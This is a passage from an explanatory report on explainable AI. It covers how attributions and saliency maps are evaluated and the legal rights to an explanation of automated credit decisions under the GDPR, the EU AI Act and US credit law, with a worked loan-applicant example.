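
Attributions don't predict an output, so testers usually judge them by removing inputs. In a deletion test, a program removes inputs one at a time, from the largest attribution to the smallest, and records the output after each removal. If the attributions are faithful, the output should change quickly at the start. Dembinsky and colleagues list 75 publications that introduced some version of this approach, more than for any other group except comparison with known answers.

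For applicant A, a program could remove an input by resetting it to the average. SHAP ranked income first, then missed payments, then the debt ratio.

| Order of removal | Score after one | Score after two | Score after three | Average rise from −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, missed payments, debt ratio | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Debt ratio, missed payments, income | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

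A random order would average 0.73, so SHAP's ranking does better than chance and the reverse ranking does worse.

An insertion test checks whether the top inputs are sufficient for the model's output, whereas a deletion test checks whether they are necessary. Insertion starts with the average applicant and puts in A's values one at a time. As in Sullivan's test, A's income alone is enough for a refusal.

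The result depends on what "removing" an input means. If the program instead resets A's inputs to those of an applicant with the same income, a debt ratio of 20 and no missed payments, removing income changes nothing. SHAP's original ranking would then average only 0.67, while a ranking with missed payments first, the debt ratio second and income last would average 1.07. If an analyst uses the same comparison applicant to calculate the attributions and to test them, the result may be good partly because both steps make the same assumption. The problem is worse for images, where testers have covered pixels with black, grey, noise or a blurred copy.

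A partly blacked-out photograph also looks unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's output may change even if the missing part didn't matter. Remove and Retrain, a method Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, is meant to avoid this. The tester removes the supposedly important inputs from all the training data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy drops.

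As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, this test evaluates an explanation method on average and can't show whether a particular explanation is right. The bank's retrained model would also not be the one that refused A. The test can also mislead when inputs overlap. If monthly repayments are always half the debt ratio, the bank can delete the debt ratio without losing accuracy, because the retrained model can use repayments instead. The debt ratio would then appear unimportant, even if the original model relied on it heavily.

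### Stability and simplicity

Stability metrics compare the explanations of similar cases. A common version looks for the worst result near a given case:

instability = largest value of (difference between explanations / difference between inputs)

The loan model's SHAP attributions are very stable, because an extra thousand of income always changes the income attribution by 0.05. Advice from the bank that refuses only medium-sized loans is much less stable. The bank tells an applicant for 9,900 to request 4,900 less and an applicant for 10,100 to request 4,900 more. The advice differs by 9,800 and the requests by 200, so instability is at least 9,800/200 = 49, and it grows without limit for requests closer to 10,000. Both pieces of advice are correct, so a poor stability score may come from the model rather than the explanation.

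A good score can be just as misleading. If the bank sent everybody it refused a letter that said only "your income", the explanations would get a perfect stability score, whatever the real reasons for the refusals.

Researchers measure an explanation's simplicity by counting the inputs with attributions above some threshold, the rules in a list, the levels in a tree or the words in a sentence. Some measure the size of the explanation as a computer file, on the theory that simpler explanations compress better. These counts are easy to reproduce but hard to compare across different kinds of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask, for example, how to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few prototypes.

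The income rule has one condition and the loan formula has four parameters, so the rule scores better on simplicity even though it describes the model badly. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that no single aim is enough and that faithfulness should come first, because an explanation without it can be completely arbitrary.

### Whether people can predict the model and decide better

To measure what an explanation adds to simulatability, researchers can compare how well people predict the model's output with and without it:

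gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

In the drink-driving experiment, the gain from counterfactuals was 4.6 percentage points.

The test cases need to include changed inputs, or people can succeed with a bad theory of the model. A volunteer who learned the income rule would correctly predict the model's decisions for all five original applicants, but for only two of the five changed ones. The tester could also ask what A needs to do to get the loan. The volunteer would say that A must earn 45,000, but the model would still refuse A at that income, with a score of −0.75.

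People can predict a model well without making better decisions, so researchers also measure decisions directly. They usually compare people who see the model's prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction, as in Biran and McKeown's experiment with shares. Comparing people's performance with the model's own is also important, because participants in the apartment experiments would generally have done better by copying its predictions.

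An overall accuracy figure can hide a change in how people use the model. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly. Without explanations, loan officers follow it in 70 of the 80 cases where it is right and 10 of the 20 where it is wrong, so they make 80 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow it in 78 of the cases where it is right and 18 where it is wrong. They still make 80 correct decisions, but they catch only two of the model's mistakes instead of ten. Such overreliance is a realistic danger. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2021 study by van der Waa and others as evidence that people trust predictions more readily when they come with explanations, often without examining the explanations carefully.

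Results also vary with the task, as they did between spotting fake hotel reviews and judging the tone of a text, so an average over many experiments depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. A bank that wants to know whether explanations will help its loan officers would learn more from a small trial with its own staff than from that average.

### Scrambling the network's weights

Another way to test an explanation method is to break the model and see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with heatmaps that explain the outputs of image networks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If the bank replaced its three weights with random numbers and A's letter stayed the same, the letter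 could not be describing the formula.

Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals, failed the test because it produced nearly the same heatmaps however many layers were random. Combining it with another method, GradCAM, also failed. Plain gradients and GradCAM on its own passed because their heatmaps changed substantially.

The failed heatmaps had looked convincing because they followed the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model, produces very similar pictures.

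Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. A person could still make out the bird in the heatmap after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. Anyone who looked only at the strength of each pixel would have missed this change.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a heatmap of a medical scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the heatmap could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

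In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned how much the weight test proves. They pointed out that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture, so a random network may respond to it just as a trained one does. The two heatmaps can then be similar even if the method is sound. They designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the picture. For example, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of objects. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed the test. Plain gradients also passed, and they concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

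Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, a heatmap of pure random noise gets an excellent score because two sets of noise never resemble each other, so the test favours noisy methods. Second, randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the layers above can't either, and a faithful heatmap should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation.

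Binder and colleagues also compared methods by blurring parts of each picture and measuring the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test, the reverse of their ranking on the weight test.

Both critiques are consistent with requiring an explanation to depend on the model. A heatmap that stays the same on a well-chosen task is a good reason to doubt the method, but a large change is only weak evidence for it. Researchers still treat a large change as stronger evidence than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes a large change in its heatmaps as a sign that they highlight what the network really sees, although heatmaps of random noise would change at least as much.

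### Faithfulness against plausibility

Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, concerns whether an explanation convinces people. Dembinsky and colleagues, citing Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) and others, say that an explanation can have one without the other and conclude that researchers should evaluate them separately.

*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that diagnoses cancer from images but relies on the hospital's name in the picture. A faithful heatmap highlights the name. Doctors would find this explanation ridiculous, but they need to see it. An unfaithful heatmap might highlight the tumour, which would please the doctors but hide the network's reliance on the name.

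If a researcher rated both heatmaps from 0 to 1 for faithfulness and plausibility, the faithful one might get 1.0 and 0.2, and the unfaithful one 0.2 and 1.0. Both would average 0.6, so the average would not show which heatmap is faithful, which is the difference that matters to a patient.

People can't judge an explanation method separately from the model just by looking at an explanation. A strange explanation may be the fault of either one, while a sensible one may mean that both work or that a bad method is hiding the flaws of a bad model. Gilpin and colleagues also cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people are satisfied with empty information if it has the form of an explanation.

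The most common group of metrics in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, with 119 publications, compares explanations with known answers. In 69 of these publications, the answers come from people, who might mark the part of a photograph that contains a bird. A high score then shows plausibility, meaning that the explanation matches human expectations. A heatmap that always highlights the centre can score well, because photographers tend to put the subject there.

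The other 50 publications use artificial data in which the researchers know the correct reason because they built it in. For example, they might add a small mark to some pictures and train the network to give those pictures a particular label. If an explanation highlights the mark, that is better evidence of faithfulness, as long as the network learned to use the mark and no other clue. An analyst can check explanations of the loan model even more directly, by comparing them with the known formula.

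The distinction is especially important for language models, whose explanations are fluent whether or not they are accurate. Researchers have had few automatic metrics for explanations in ordinary language. Dembinsky and colleagues found reports of only two of their 41 groups of metrics being used on such explanations, although they think another 15 could be adapted.

### What researchers check in practice

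*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, July 2026) surveys 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper.

| What the paper contains | Share of 617 papers |
|---|---|
| A new explanation method | 77% |
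| A claim to have tested faithfulness | 56% |
| A new metric | 17% |
| A user study | 11% |
| A formal definition of what an explanation should achieve | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With so few checks, Gemini's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and even a 12% error rate could badly distort a figure as low as 11%. Still, the gap between 77% and 11% is too large to be mostly error. The 56% includes any paper that claimed to test faithfulness, however good the test was. The survey left out conferences on human–computer interaction, which publish more user studies.

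Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen of them, or 44.1%, did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only 35.3% had used quantitative metrics, and 11.8% had run user studies. Faithfulness was either untested or assumed by 23.5%. When choosing a method, 52.9% looked for one that was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% looked for one backed by rigorous research.

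Even so, 44.1% said explanations had helped their project significantly, and 32.4% said moderately. Explanations may well have helped, since a rough clue can lead a developer to a real bug. But people who can't check an explanation will have trouble telling whether it helped or merely reassured them. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer.

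They say metrics are little used partly because many have never been shown to matter for any practical task. They propose treating each metric as a hypothesis to test. If the bank thought that stable explanations helped loan officers, it would first run an experiment to see whether the stability score predicted the officers' performance, and use the score afterwards only if it did. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended something similar nine years earlier.

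A metric that passes such a test can still lose its value if developers optimise for it. Many counterfactual methods already search for the closest realistic change, so Dembinsky and colleagues warn against judging their results by closeness and realism alone.

### Scoring a justification

Justification is harder to measure because it requires judging whether a decision is right. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer who wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor data can check the explanation against the software. The passenger may want to know that the car hit the wall to save a life, but nobody can determine from the software whether saving that life was worth the risk to the passenger.

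*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) separates explainability from truth, because an explanation can be of high quality and still be wrong. A justification needs premises that are true and that support the decision, so a high score for explanation quality doesn't show that either condition is met.

A bank could still measure several things that bear on whether its refusals are justified.

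| Possible metric | What it would measure | How a bad decision could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refused applicants who accept the reason | Persuasiveness | A good writer can make a false reason convincing |
| Share of independent reviewers who endorse the decision | Agreement among reviewers | The reviewers may have the same prejudice |
| How well the stated reasons predict other decisions | Whether the bank really uses those reasons | The bank may apply an unfair rule consistently |
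| Share of cases in which the records would not support the opposite decision equally well | How far the reasons limit the bank's choice | A strict rule can still be unfair |
| Error rates for different groups | The quality of the predictions, and who suffers from mistakes | Accurate predictions may rest on grounds the bank has no right to use |

The fourth metric would address the problem that Zhou and Joachims found in criminal records, where true statements could have defended opposite decisions in 69% of cases. Justifications provide little protection when this is possible so often, however reasonable each letter sounds. A lower figure would be an improvement, but it would not show that the remaining reasons were good.

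Combining several of these measures into one score requires somebody to decide how much each is worth. Suppose the bank's formula predicts repayment correctly for 90% of applicants, but its refusal rates for two groups differ by 20 percentage points. A revised formula is correct for 85%, with a difference of 5 points. The bank could score them by

score = accuracy − w × difference in refusal rates

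The old formula scores higher when w is 0.2 (86 to 84), and the revised one scores higher when w is 0.5 (82.5 to 80). They tie when w is one third.

The bank cannot determine from its loan records what w should be. Its shareholders and applicants may agree on every measurement and still choose different values, because w represents how much accuracy the bank should give up for more equal treatment. They may also disagree about whether equal refusal rates are the right goal, since the groups may differ in how often they repay. If the bank published its value of w, applicant A could at least see and dispute that choice.

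## What laws ask for under these words

Applicant A may want to see how the bank weighs accuracy against equal treatment, but European and US laws on explanation give A much more limited rights. These laws use several of the six words and differ in who must provide the information and who receives it.

| Rule | Who must provide it | Who receives it | What they receive | Closest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
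| EU data protection law, Article 15 | The organisation behind an automated decision | The person affected | A plain account of how it used their data | Explainability, sometimes through a counterfactual |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The supplier of a high-risk system | The organisation that uses it | A system whose output it can interpret | Transparency, with explainability where the output needs it |
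| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Suppliers and users of certain systems | People who encounter the system or its output | Notice that AI is involved | Transparency |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explainability |
| US credit law | The lender | The applicant | Specific reasons for the refusal | Explainability |

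None of these rules requires the bank to justify its formula or to measure how good its explanations are. Anti-discrimination laws come closer to requiring a justification, because they can force a lender to defend the effects of its criteria.

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under Article 15, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase required, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, gave an answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

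A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give or extend a contract for 10 euros a month to a customer, called CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B), which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to tell her about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not let her understand how D&B had reached the score.

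The ruling became final, but D&B told CK nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK challenged that decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, and the court appointed an expert to work out what information D&B had to give her.

According to the expert, D&B would have to disclose the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex, along with the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, D&B would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

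According to the information D&B gave CK, her credit was very good, but the operator had relied on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month. This discrepancy gave a reason to care about verification to the Vienna court, which asked the CJEU what counts as meaningful information and whether the person must be able to verify it.

The CJEU first interpreted the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant", others use one closer to "important", and the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles D&B had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and D&B can't refuse to give one because its calculations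 are complex.

For the same reason, D&B could not satisfy the law just by sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. Neither would be concise or intelligible enough. The legal right therefore differs from transparency in the sense of disclosure, since an organisation could publish its whole algorithm and still owe the person an explanation.

The judgment also mentions counterfactuals, though not by that name. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different personal data "would have led to a different result". The judgment therefore permits a counterfactual explanation but does not require one, and it leaves the Vienna court to decide whether one is enough in CK's case.

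A counterfactual alone might not be enough for applicant A. The CJEU also said people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. If the bank wrote only that an income of 60,000 would have got A the loan, A would not learn that the missed payment had counted. It would be safer for the bank to name all three inputs and then say what changes would have reversed the refusal.

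Because the explanation must describe what D&B "actually applied", the law arguably requires faithfulness. A surrogate that agrees with a network on 85% of cases could give A a clear and concise account of a procedure the bank never used. But the judgment sets no minimum faithfulness score, so a court would have to decide how much error to accept in an approximation.

The CJEU did not impose the expert's list for verification. It pointed out that CK has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct, and that this right also covers the credit profile D&B sent to the operator. If the profile differed from what D&B had told her, D&B would have to explain the difference.

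### Trade secrets

An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data whenever access would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

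If the bank claimed that its three weights were secret, a judge could therefore look at them without showing them to A. The judge might let the bank withhold the exact figures but make it disclose the inputs and a counterfactual. This compromise seems workable, but it requires a judge or official who can tell whether the bank's description fits the formula. D&B's "equal weighting", for example, would have sounded harmless to anyone who could not check it.

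### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks. It distinguishes a provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from a deployer, which uses it. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many high-risk uses. According to the National Law Review, these include credit assessment. The examples below assume that the loan model counts as an AI system, which is debatable because its formula is so simple.

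Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. If the bank bought its model from a software company, the company would owe this duty to the bank, and A would have no claim under it. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits, much as a model card does. The Act does not require the model itself to be interpretable, so a provider could sell a neural network with an attribution program if the bank's staff could interpret the scores correctly.

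Article 50 uses "transparency" in a much narrower sense. According to the European Commission, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, and AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. If A asked the bank's chatbot about the refusal, the chatbot's provider would have to make sure A knew it was a chatbot, but Article 50 would not require anyone to explain to A how the chatbot or the loan model worked.

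The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (other than those for critical infrastructure) and has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

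Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help A if a loan officer considered the model's score and then personally refused the loan. But it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. In 2023 the CJEU ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 therefore matters most when the officer gives the score some weight but also makes a real judgment. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR right and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit Article 86's practical effect.

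BEUC, which represents consumer organisations from over 30 European countries, is more hopeful. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026) argues that the reasoning in CK's case should also apply to Article 86, because both laws speak of meaningful information or explanations. BEUC wants explanations to contain enough detail for people to notice breaches of the Act and complain to a regulator. It also wants companies to send explanations without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse.

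### What applies in December 2026

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late.

| Provision | Application date |
|---|---|
| Article 50, notices and marks | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50, machine-readable marks from systems already on the market by then | 2 December 2026 |
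| Article 13, for uses in Annex III such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Not itself postponed, but tied to postponed rules |

It is unclear whether A could rely on Article 86 today. The amendment did not delay Article 86, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to credit assessment until December 2027. A's right under the GDPR does not depend on these dates.

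High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years. How far the exemption reaches will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

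In 1976, long before the term "explainable AI" came into use, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give applicants reasons for denying credit. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination and to let applicants correct mistakes and learn where their credit fell short.

Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It can't simply write that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the required score. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

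Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender must give the real reasons for its decision, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders must be able to identify the reasons for a decision even when the model is opaque. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest item from the Bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the actual reason. The circulars only interpret existing law. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for black boxes, so the Bureau could withdraw both circulars without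 changing it.

A lawful notice to A could be very short. The bank might list two reasons from the sample form, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". This notice contains no figures and need not mention the model, so it would give A much less information than a European court might require.

The bank would still have to decide which reasons were the principal ones. For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who barely qualified. It can also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

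For the loan model, the first method gives the same numbers as SHAP when SHAP uses the average applicant as the comparison. For the second method, suppose that applicants who narrowly qualify have an average income of 44, an average debt ratio of 20 and an average of 0.4 missed payments, which gives a score of 0.08.

| Method | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Top two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
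| Points compared with all applicants | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | Income, missed payments |
| Points compared with those who narrowly qualified | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.48 | Missed payments, debt ratio |
| Counterfactual that changes one input | Raise to 60 | Cut to 5 | No change is enough | Income, debt ratio |

If the bank gives two reasons, each method produces a different pair. The bank could lawfully give A either of the first two pairs. The counterfactual pair is riskier because it omits the missed payment, which both accepted methods rank first or second. A sentence about an income of 60,000 might therefore help satisfy a court in Vienna but leave out a reason that an American lender has to give.

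The bank can avoid the problem by listing all its inputs, since there are only three. A lender whose network processes thousands of transactions can't do this, so it has to group the inputs into a few reasons. The choice of method and comparison group may then determine which reasons the lender gives the applicant.

### Transparency as a means or as a property

Lawyers and computer scientists can mean different things when they call a system transparent. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) call this the "transparency gap" in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, which compares explainability research with the GDPR and the 2021 draft of the AI Act. In their account, the law treats transparency as a means to ends, above all accountability and the protection of rights, whereas researchers treat it as a property of the model and an end in itself.

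A trustworthy system gives its users good reasons to accept its output as correct, while an accountable one lets people work out who is to blame when the output is wrong. If a clerk mistakenly recorded that a loan applicant had missed a payment, the bank's loan formula would not show who made the error or who has to correct it. The bank would need records and a complaints procedure for that.

Gyevnar and colleagues warn that lawmakers will leave many harms untouched if they adopt the narrow technical meaning, and will write requirements that nobody can meet if they expect too much of explanation methods. The draft Act, for instance, said that the people overseeing a high-risk system should "fully understand" its capacities and limitations, which is impossible if the system is a black box. The final Act instead requires a proper understanding of the relevant capacities and limitations.

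They also object to testing an explanation program separately from the model it explains, because a program that works well on one model may mislead people about another. They argue that an incorrect explanation can do more damage than none. Yet the draft did not address how to account for explanations' effects on the people who receive them.

In *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), Nannini, Balayn and Smith reviewed policy documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that many relied on "coarse notions" of explanation. They say this was partly because researchers had not agreed on what makes an explanation of an algorithm valid.

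The two fields do differ, but less sharply than Gyevnar and colleagues suggest, since many researchers, including Mei and colleagues, already judge transparency by what people can do with it. CK's case supports Gyevnar and colleagues' reading of the law, because the CJEU defined the explanation by its purpose, which was to let her contest the decision. But that purpose depends on a technical property, which is that the explanation accurately describes what D&B did. CK could not contest the assessment effectively with an account that was easy to follow but inaccurate.

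### Whether a right to an explanation helps

Before CK's case, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The strongest wording is in a recital, which is part of the preamble and not binding, but Goodman and Flaxman argued that the right followed from the binding articles. The CJEU settled the question in that case by recognising "a genuine right to an explanation".

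Gyevnar and colleagues report Edwards and Veale's warning that a right to an explanation may be an illusion. An organisation could keep making poor automated decisions as long as it sent everyone an explanation, even if people could not use it to challenge the result. The explanation might then make a bad system look legitimate. Edwards and Veale would prefer a "right to better decisions", pursued partly by assessing how a system affects people's data rights.

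Gyevnar and colleagues support this warning by citing Bayamlıoğlu, who wants the debate to start from the right to contest a decision, which the GDPR grants separately. On this view, an explanation is worth having if it helps someone use that right, so even a clear letter would fail if it gave A nothing to challenge. The CJEU likewise said that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

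Explanations can work well for correcting mistakes about an individual. If a bank tells an applicant that a missed payment lowered their score, and they never missed one, they can have the record corrected, even if their income and debts would still lead to a refusal.

Explanations help much less when the data are right but the rule is bad. Suppose the bank penalizes missed payments far too heavily. A can ask for a human to review the case, but the GDPR does not entitle A to a better formula, and one person's letter shows little about how the bank treats everybody else. Finding that kind of fault requires impact assessments and audits as well as explanations.

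Contesting a decision also takes persistence. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still in court trying to have the ruling enforced. Few people would litigate that long over 10 euros a month, and a company that expects them to give up has little reason to explain its decisions well.

Another argument for the right applies even if few people use it. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Jongepier and Keymolen's view that people are often owed an explanation for choices by others that significantly affect them and that they do not understand. If a human decision-maker would have owed A an explanation, the bank should still owe one when a machine decides. American credit law already follows this principle. It has always required the lender to give reasons, whoever or whatever assessed the application.

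## Where the terms overlap, come apart and fall short

Researchers disagree about whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing and, if they don't, which property depends on the other.

### Three views of interpretability and explainability

In *GFGE*, a framework for describing how different methods produce explanations, Zhong (2026) distinguishes three views of how interpretability relates to explainability. The first, which Zhong attributes to Lipton, Rudin and Mittelstadt, among others, is that interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability. Someone who can follow a model can also explain its outputs, as the bank's analyst could for A using only the formula. The opposite view, which Zhong attributes to a 2018 paper by Gilpin and others, is that every explainable model is interpretable, but some interpretable models do not yield valid explanations. The third view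 treats the words as synonyms. Zhong's examples are Miller, Christoph Molnar's textbook, and the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* by Arrieta and colleagues.

Miller equates interpretability with explainability, using Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability for both: the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. He reserves "explanation" for one way of reaching that understanding. In his terms, the loan model is interpretable and explainable before anyone writes to A, and the letter is an explanation.

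Arrieta and colleagues complain about the "interchangeable misuse" of the terms, so they fit the synonym view badly. They describe interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one that covers anything a model does to clarify its workings. But they then define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms", so both definitions include explaining. That may be why Zhong grouped them with Miller.

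A neural network with a SHAP program attached is a problem for the other two views. SHAP produces an account of the network's outputs even though people can't follow the network itself, which would be impossible if interpretability were strictly a prerequisite for explainability. Zhong reports a weaker claim, that a model with a transparent mechanism can explain its outputs by default. This is true of the loan model, as long as a person gives the explanation.

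The network also seems to be a counterexample to the view that explainable models are always interpretable, unless an explanation has to meet a high standard to count. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) quotes such a standard from Hansen and Rieger, who require an explanation to communicate what the model does and to approximate the model closely enough for an audit. Three attributions for A would not meet that standard, so part of the disagreement is about how good an explanation has to be.

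Čyras and colleagues themselves treat explainability as the broader concept. An explainable system produces details or reasons, which give people something more interpretable than the system itself. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, quote three conflicting definitions from earlier surveys and add a fourth. In their definition, explainability provides insights to an audience that needs them, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights, rather than the model, make sense given what the audience knows. A letter about debt ratios could then be interpretable to a loan officer but not to A, whatever model the bank used.

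Zhong's own definitions leave room for most of these uses. They draw on a distinction from research on knowledge management between sense-reading, which is interpreting information one receives, and sense-giving, which is conveying meaning to somebody else. Interpretation is the reading, and explanation is the giving. Zhong then separates five capacities, all of which matter to A's refusal:

1. Interpretability of the data: the analyst knows what the bank's records count as a missed payment.
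2. Interpretability of the model: the analyst can follow the formula.
3. Post-hoc interpretability: the analyst can learn more by running a program such as SHAP.
4. Explainability of the result: the bank can turn the findings into a letter that answers A's question.
5. Interpretability of the explanation: A can understand the letter.

Any of these capacities can fail while the others succeed. Writers who work on different capacities may well define the terms differently without disagreeing about how anything works.

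### Standards bodies and specialists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risks, that transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. For A, what happened is a score of −1.0 and a refusal, and the formula is how the system reached them. The "why" might be that a low income and a missed payment suggest A will struggle to repay. NIST is revising the framework.

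NIST also describes explainability as a representation of a system's underlying mechanisms, and interpretability as the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. Many specialists use the words almost the other way round. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems, ten in industry and five at universities. Ten of the 15 tied interpretability to the model's inner workings, which NIST puts under explainability. Ten also tied explainability to the model's outputs, including why it made a particular prediction, which NIST puts under interpretability.

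Seven of the 15 also said the terms were interchangeable, so at least two of those seven must also have linked interpretability to inner workings. They may see a difference in emphasis that they usually ignore. The sample is small, and Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from the percentages. Still, they found that practitioners used the terms more consistently than academic researchers did, so outsiders misusing technical language are not the only source of the confusion.

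The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published the technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* in September 2025. It acknowledges a "terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term, because the specification is meant to help organisations comply with rules that use any of these terms. It defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

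This definition depends on what counts as a reason. A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification accepts two kinds. A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A *justification* is information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it influenced the system. Either becomes an explanation when expressed in a way people can understand. Under the draft, the bank could explain its refusal of A with statistics about low-income borrowers that its network never used. A European court that wants to know the procedure the bank actually applied would not accept those statistics as an explanation.

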